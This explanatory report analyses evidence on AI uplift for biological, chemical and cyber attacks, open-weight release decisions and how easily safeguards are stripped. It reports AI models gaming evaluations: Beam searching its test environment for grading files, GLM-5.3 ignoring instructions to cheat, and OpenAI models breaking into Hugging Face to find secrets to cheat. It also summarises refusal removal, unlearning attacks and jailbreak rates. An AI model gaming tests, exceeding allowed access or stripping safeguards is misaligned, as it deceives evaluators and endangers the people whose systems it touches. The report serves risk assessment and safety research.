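- In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. This fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant.
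- People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

The pooled estimate warrants some caution because the researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The significant result for growing cells also excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Still, the evidence fits a benefit between nothing and slightly more than a doubling better than it fits either no uplift or a large uplift.

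Participants with and without access to AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

AI helped a lot at the computer but little in the laboratory, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a reason besides lack of manual skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list, and the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks showed that many had made mistakes at this step, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including wrong ones,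 and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people began the laboratory work with the right fragments and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the first count implied.

The 41% may overstate what novices can do, since those who chose well may also have been better at lab work. But if bad advice caused much of the failure, better models can remove that part of the barrier without anyone becoming more skilful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions much worse. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

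The trial also supports part of what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. The sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Most people in both groups failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and carry one project through from beginning to end. But participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and an attacker could do all three.

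The largest unknown is how much newer models would have helped. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so anyone can now download a model much more capable than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence consists of examples of models giving such guidance. Hong's trial does not refute their conclusion, because a model may be able to give correct guidance even if most novices fail to get it or follow it. But a release decision depends on how many more people would succeed because of the model, which cannot be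 determined from examples.

### How Reflection assessed Beam

For Beam, Reflection combined exams, tool tasks and a small planning trial. The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* gives these results for biology:

| Test | Beam's score | Place among 13 models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 52% | Tied for 3rd | 21.1% |
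| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Designing DNA fragments, with tools | 82.1% | 11th | None given |
| Getting DNA orders past screening, with tools | 27.9% | 11th | None given |

Beam led the pathogen test by one correct answer in 300, and the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other. The comparison with people is more informative. Beam scored nearly twice 31%, which is already above the median for expert biologists who answered questions in their own fields.

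Beam did worse with tools, which suggests that ranking models by knowledge is a poor way to judge what they can do. Its results on the screening task also varied a lot between attempts. It averaged 27.9%, but counting only the best of three attempts at each problem raised its score to 51.6%, the fifth-best result. An attacker with the weights can run the model as often as they like, so the best attempt matters too, provided they can recognise it. During these tasks, Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain the grading rules. It found nothing useful, but a model that identifies a task as a likely test may behave differently with a real user.

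The planning trial involved 20 people with no science background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

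Most of that difference comes from one Kimi user, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average drops to about 1.1. Only one of the ten Beam users and two of the ten Kimi users scored above zero. If the two models were equally helpful, there would still be a 50% chance that fewer of those three people were Beam users than Kimi users.

Reflection acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, but concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Reflection measured only the difference between the two models, which would be zero if both had helped equally, however much they helped.

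The comparison with Kimi K3 suits Reflection's chosen baseline of other open-weight models. The many zeros are also some evidence, since a novice who scores zero with a model has gained nothing that the grading could detect. But we should look at the highest scores rather than the average or typical one, because a release reaches a huge number of people and the danger comes from the few who would get furthest. We need to know whether the person who scored 56 would have done nearly as well with a search engine, and we can't tell from this trial.

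Ten people per group is also too few to estimate how rare such a person is. If one in ten succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.25% to 44%, or from two or three successes to more than 400 among a thousand similar people. If two in ten succeed, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the two groups' ranges mostly overlap. A trial would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

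Beam's users may also have scored lower because the model refused some of their requests, even if it was just as capable. In a separate test of 398 dangerous biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 and most of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. Reflection does not report how many requests Beam refused in the planning trial. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing, so the trial may understate what a modified Beam could do.

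Reflection's biological and chemical sections describe no test of Beam with its refusals removed. Reflection hired the security company Gray Swan to try to persuade Beam to comply, using an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. This is useful evidence of how well Beam resists persuasion, but it doesn't measure how much Beam could help someone who had removed its refusals. Beam rarely refused on most of the exams and tool tasks for which Reflection counted refusals, so those scores are probably closer to what Beam could do without refusals.

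There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection used one multiple-choice exam of 408 questions, on which Beam scored 62.4%. The 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and guessing would give 25%. The questions are public, so some models may have been trained on them. The scoring method also takes the model's most probable answer letter without letting it reason first, which could understate a reasoning model's knowledge. Apart from Gray Swan's persuasion tests, Reflection reports no chemical tasks with tools and no trial with people.

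The exams and tool tasks reasonably support Reflection's "Limited" rating for biology, since several rivals did as well or better. The same rating for chemistry is based mainly on a single exam.

### What would count as material uplift

Most developers' safety frameworks require stricter precautions for a model that would give a non-expert material help with a mass-casualty weapon. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found that these frameworks share three requirements. The users must be non-experts, the model's help must let them produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the model must give expert-level instruction that leads to material uplift. They take "material" to mean both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

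To make this testable, they define each part before collecting any data. For a biological weapon, a non-expert is someone who has passed at least one relevant university-level course but has not finished a biology degree. The attack must be intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts who don't know which plans used AI grade each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

Participants work in three groups. The first writes a plan without the model and then revises it with the model, the second only writes a plan without the model, and the third uses the model from the start. Comparing the groups lets researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. This matters because a person who already has a plan may need a different kind of help. Nemesys also built the grading criteria for Reflection's trial, but that trial had no group working without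 AI.

When Gupta and colleagues applied this design, plans people wrote with the model sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions. But they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. Expert-level ratings alone don't show uplift, because people with a search engine may write plans that are nearly as good.

If a model can be released whenever a trial finds no statistically significant uplift, a developer could pass by testing too few people, because smaller trials are less likely to detect a real effect. A safer rule would require the upper end of the trial's uncertainty interval to fall below the level of uplift that society could not accept. Reflection's trial had 20 participants and rules out almost no level of uplift. Hong's trial probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold improvement at a typical laboratory task for novices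 using mid-2025 models.

Someone still has to decide what level of uplift is unacceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted that if a future repeat of Hong's trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but it connects a laboratory result to the harm people care about. Hong's interval for a typical task lies below fivefold, but a developer of a 2026 model can't rely on that interval and would need new data.

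The burden of proof matters as much as the measured uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Reflection, by contrast, treated a trial too small to detect much as evidence of no material uplift. Caution is easier for a closed developer, which can add filters now and relax them later. For a developer about to publish weights, caution may mean not publishing at all, so larger and better trials are worth the expense.

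### Novices and trained attackers

Most of these studies test novices, partly because novices are easier to recruit and partly because lack of knowledge is their most obvious barrier, but "novice" covers very different people. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Hong's participants had little prior knowledge but had a complete laboratory and eight weeks, while Reflection's had no science background, no laboratory and five hours. Results from either group are weak evidence of how much a model would help a graduate student with access to a university laboratory, and weaker still for a state programme.

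People with some training may well gain more from a model than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that even basic university biology helps a user ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this is why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped the participants in their trial. They found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, but this was a weak test because nearly everyone in the trial was a beginner.

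Trained people also face fewer of the other barriers. Many already have equipment, a plausible reason to order materials, and colleagues to ask. A model that helps them fix one difficult step could be enough, as in the invented example of the biologist above. There are fewer trained people than novices, and most would never consider an attack, but a trial with novices will not detect the danger from those who would. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

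Some evidence also comes from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). None of the scientists necessarily meant harm, since the same research can serve medicine. But the cases involved trained people, whom most uplift trials leave out. Anthropic noticed and blocked the chats, which no developer could have done with a downloaded model.

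## Measuring help with cyberattacks and with defence against them

In hacking, a model can do the work itself, whereas someone who follows its advice on making a biological virus still has to do the laboratory work. A person names a target, and an agent (a model connected to tools that let it act on a computer) runs commands and uses the results to choose what to try next. Researchers can therefore give the model a practice target and measure how far it gets, without having to recruit novices and wait eight weeks.

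Running attack code also shows almost at once whether it works, so a model can revise and retry hundreds of times at only the cost of computing. This quick feedback makes hacking an easy skill to train. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

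Attackers and defenders also need a model to be good at the same things. To fix a flaw, a company first has to find it and usually has to prove that it is real, which is most of what an attacker needs too. When Claude found serious flaws in open-source software in early 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the ability was "dual use" (Fortune, 2026). A measurement of how well a model hacks is therefore also a rough measurement of how much it could help defenders. Whether it helps them in practice depends on who has the model and what they do with the flaws it finds.

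### Attacks on simulated company networks

The most realistic public tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and flaws. The tester gives the model initial access and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as stealing a password and using it to get into another machine. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

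Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, in April 2026. Britain's testers then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

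| Model | Weights | Test | Result | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Median $168 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | Never succeeded | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | The Last Ones | Got further than GLM-5.2 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About $1.19 |
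| GLM-5.3 | Open | 13 attack scenarios by the security firm Irregular | Completed 3 at least once | Not given |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with any true success rate above about 74%, so luck doesn't explain the result. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave it extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team matters a lot, because the newest closed models are much better at breaking in than at staying unnoticed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found that the model succeeded in all of its network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, against 51% for the older model. It also failed against fully hardened targets. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026)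 reports that the NCSC still thinks organisations must reassess their resilience now.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular's result for GLM-5.3 was the best it had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a model as successful if it succeeds at least once is generous, but it can be the right measure. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, twenty attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. At $46 an attempt, each success would cost about $460 on average, which is trivial for a gang that extorts companies. But a real defender may notice the failed attempts, and the ranges did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

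The counts may also include some cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests by Irregular in which the model ignored instructions and obtained answers in forbidden ways. A tester who only checks the final answer would overrate such a model. This behaviour should concern a security team that wants to run the model on its own systems, though it might not bother a criminal.

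### How GLM-5.3 became public

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. It had tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and rated more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk.

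Selected security partners then got access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). After two weeks with these partners, the company published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Z.ai admitted that it would then lose control of the model, but argued against reserving such abilities for a restricted group.

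Z.ai's own figures show why the company hesitated. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, just above the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. When Z.ai gave both models two hours to develop attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66.

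GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. If this pattern holds outside the tests, it slightly favours defenders, because they mostly need to find flaws.

GLM-5.3 was a big step up from the open models of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had measured 32% for Kimi K3, apparently on ExploitBench, and found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's score came from a different tester, so the comparison is rough. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

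### Anthropic's report and the replies to it

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a month after the weights came out. They concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own, but that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team judged that the release made malicious hackers significantly more capable, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

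Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), against 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the difference could easily be due to chance. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) adds that a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices, and that copies without safeguards were already circulating.

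Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes expensive hardware and expertise. The low price of renting a model weakens this reassurance, since a criminal who can rent a light version, or an altered copy that somebody else hosts, needs much less hardware and expertise.

The evidence on ability is solid, since CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking, twelve days before Anthropic published. The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret, because CAISI's July assessment had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed help with developing exploits. GLM-5.3 therefore added to what attackers could do more through greater hacking ability than through weaker safeguards.

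Claude is also a favourable example of a closed model. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of forbidden hacking requests, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% (OpenAI). These tests differ from Anthropic's, so the results can't be used to rank the companies, but they show that an attacker in August could get some help from a leading closed model as well. Closed providers can partly make up for incomplete refusals by watching accounts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which nobody can do to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the privacy of downloaded models could change criminal work most, because gangs could use agents at every stage of an attack with no provider watching.

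Nathan Lambert replied most directly to Anthropic, pointing out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a month is short and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When an agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's investigators could not identify the model behind it. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Their report mentions "open-source AI agents", but that phrase can refer to the software around a model, and the model itself may have been closed.

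Everyone in this dispute has money at stake:

- Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model of similar ability threatens that business. Its report also makes its own restricted release of Mythos Preview look wise.
- Z.ai wants developers to build on its models and earns money when they use its paid service.
- Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang wants more American open models (*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026)), sells the processors that people need to run them.
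- Hugging Face depends on developers publishing models.

White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but Anthropic has opposed blanket bans. The government institutes that tested GLM-5.3 in Washington and Tokyo sell no models, although American officials have their own reasons to worry about a Chinese model. The institutes' agreement with Anthropic on the model's ability is stronger evidence than Anthropic's claim alone.

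### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented example of an open model helping defenders comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face, described in the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing, which let the agent run code on one machine. It then took control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, flagged the intrusion.

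Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions to work out what the agent had done. It first tried leading closed models through their providers' commercial services. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. No stolen credentials left the company's systems during the analysis.

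OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an evaluation, while looking for secret information that would let them cheat. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which did not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

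People quickly drew large conclusions from this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that safety requires broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

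In its own, more careful disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an emergency. That advice is sound because an organisation under attack can't wait for a provider to approve its account, and even an approved account would have meant sending live credentials to another company.

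The incident supports releasing GLM-5.2 more than it supports releasing stronger models, because reading logs doesn't require the ability to build a Chrome exploit. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2's weights, so investigators would still have had the model if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed. A developer who cites this incident to justify releasing a new model needs to show which defensive tasks the existing open models can't do.

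Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a security company, said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier. This suggests that earlier open-weight models weren't good enough. The article also reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's limits.

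### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A better model helps defenders only if somebody acts on the flaws it finds, which takes several steps, nearly all of which an attacker can skip. A person has to confirm the flaw, tell whoever maintains the software, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install the fix.

Models have sped up the search for flaws far more obviously than the rest of the work. Participants in Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai's testers found 2,436, an average of nine for each project they examined. These figures count flaws found, which then have to be fixed. Even confirming a flaw can take a lot of human time. In one exercise that noze describes, people sorted by hand through 759 crashes that looked like possible flaws and found nine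 previously unknown ones.

A rise in reports can overwhelm a team that previously kept up. Suppose volunteers can fix 20 flaws a month, and the number of reports rises from 15 to 60. Their backlog then grows by 40 a month and reaches 240 after six months, when a new report will wait a year unless the team puts it ahead of others. The backlog need not last, because models can write fixes as well as find flaws, but someone still has to review the fixes before millions of people install them.

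Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and exploit it before users update. GLM-5.3 has identified flaws this way from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. The danger lasts longest for systems that are rarely updated, and SecureWorld's *Alert* points to industrial equipment and connected devices. A factory, for example, may have to stop production to update a controller.

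### What a head start is worth

For a flaw that defenders find as soon as they get a capable model, the time that users remain exposed is roughly:

exposure = time to fix and install − defenders' head start

If an organisation can put a fix in place in less time than defenders' head start, the fix arrives before attackers get the model. Z.ai's partners had GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the public did. With that head start, an organisation that needs six weeks to put a fix in place would be exposed for four weeks. With the nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the same organisation would have had the fix in place before the release. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year would be exposed for about 50 weeks with the two-week head start and about 32 weeks with the longer one.

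This gives Z.ai a reasonable defence, since some defenders had used a model of similar ability since April, and Z.ai's own two weeks added to that time. But only Glasswing's participants had the long head start. Everyone benefits when they fix widely shared software, but a company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to search the code that only it runs. The public release of GLM-5.3 gave that company a model to defend itself with on the same day that it gave the model to attackers.

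How much public weights help defenders therefore depends on how good the alternative is. Vetted access could give defenders the stronger model without giving it to criminals, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 for the organisations it admits. OpenAI has likewise made a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). But the provider chooses who gets access, and can easily leave out small firms, volunteer programmers and foreign hospitals. Access can also end suddenly. SecureWorld notes that Mythos users lost access in June, and says that either Anthropic or an American regulator can withdraw it at will.

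A developer whose model is well ahead of other open models in hacking has a strong reason to give vetted defenders access first and widen it in stages. Defenders can find many flaws in two weeks, but most of the world needs longer to install the fixes. The case for then publishing the weights is strongest when the important fixes are in place and many legitimate defenders still can't get equal help any other way. It is weakest when the early-access programme already reaches most legitimate defenders and the software at risk runs on machines that people seldom update.

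## Testing how easily the safeguards can be removed

Within about a month of GLM-5.3's release, people were sharing copies without its safeguards. A safeguard does more to reduce the harm from an open-weight model when removing it takes more skill, money and time. Safeguards range from filters that run beside the model, which are the shallowest, to decisions before training about what to leave out of the training data, which are the deepest. Deeper safeguards generally last longer, but none withstands everyone who tries to remove it.

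### Filters and refusal training

Closed providers usually run separate programs that check what users send and what the model answers. Such a filter can block a request for help with a pathogen even if the model would have complied. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and some users, such as hospitals, may want it. But whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, so an attacker can leave it off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable to release but trivial to disable. Safety results from a developer's filtered service therefore don't carry over to the published weights.

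Refusal training is a slightly deeper safeguard because it changes the weights. The developer trains the model on many dangerous requests so that it learns to decline them. But the model retains its earlier knowledge, and only a learned tendency to decline keeps that knowledge from the user.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a model's habit of refusing harmful requests can be removed. Researchers at FAR.AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They also tried refusal ablation, which requires no training. This method finds the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusing and removes it from the weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the modified models complied with up to 95%.

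Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam about knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Fine-tuning lowered the quality ratings of their answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss, so an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model much worse.

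### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous topics produce meaningless internal activity, but its processing of other topics doesn't change. If this worked fully, it would be much better than refusal training, because a model without the knowledge couldn't provide it even if its refusals were removed.

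*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested the unlearning method RMU on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. RMU cut the score to 31.2%. A range of fine-tuning attacks then raised it to an average of 64.9%, recovering about 86% of the loss.

The attacks may have retaught the model the subject, or the model may have kept the knowledge all along. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second explanation. They used a related method, circuit breaking, to suppress a model's knowledge of biological threats, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly failed, even though the text was not about biology.

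### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa's team used a method called TAR to try to make unlearning and refusals survive fine-tuning. During training, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model. The program measures how much of the dangerous ability comes back, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less of it. A second training goal is to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

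The team then tried up to 26 different attacks, most of them with 500 steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. The table gives the scores on WMDP, with those after attack averaged over all the attacks.

| WMDP subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
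| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These results were remarkable for a problem some researchers had considered hopeless. But the protected models lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on general knowledge. The method also did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

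An average over many attacks is also the wrong figure for a release decision, because an attacker can try several and use the one that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that their protection was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning than others.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and a similar method. Dombrowski and colleagues report that small changes to an attack's settings were enough to remove safeguards that their inventors had called tamper-resistant. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the retest and another study found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

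Researchers who design a defence train and test it against the attacks they have thought of. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because each team chooses its own attacks and measures of success. It offers a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 models. Anyone judging a release that relies on tamper resistance should ask for the result of the most successful attack, preferably one run by an outside team free to choose its own settings.

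### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. To test how hard that is, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version also used a small language model to let harmless documents back in during the final stage. Even this two-step filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

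Always choosing the longest answer on the public WMDP biology exam scores 46%, only slightly less than the roughly 50% that the unfiltered model scored. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

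The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, restored none of the missing knowledge. The team also mixed false biology documents into the training data for added protection, but this didn't clearly help.

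The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two processors. At a few dollars an hour for each, that would cost little more than a hundred dollars. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They think the main obstacle is good training material. Building the WMDP exams and their document collections cost over $200,000, and material that teaches weapon-making would be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good an attacker's collection would have to be. Filtering therefore probably protects well against a novice but poorly against a state laboratory.

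Several 2026 studies support the basic finding, though with smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They deleted individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation.

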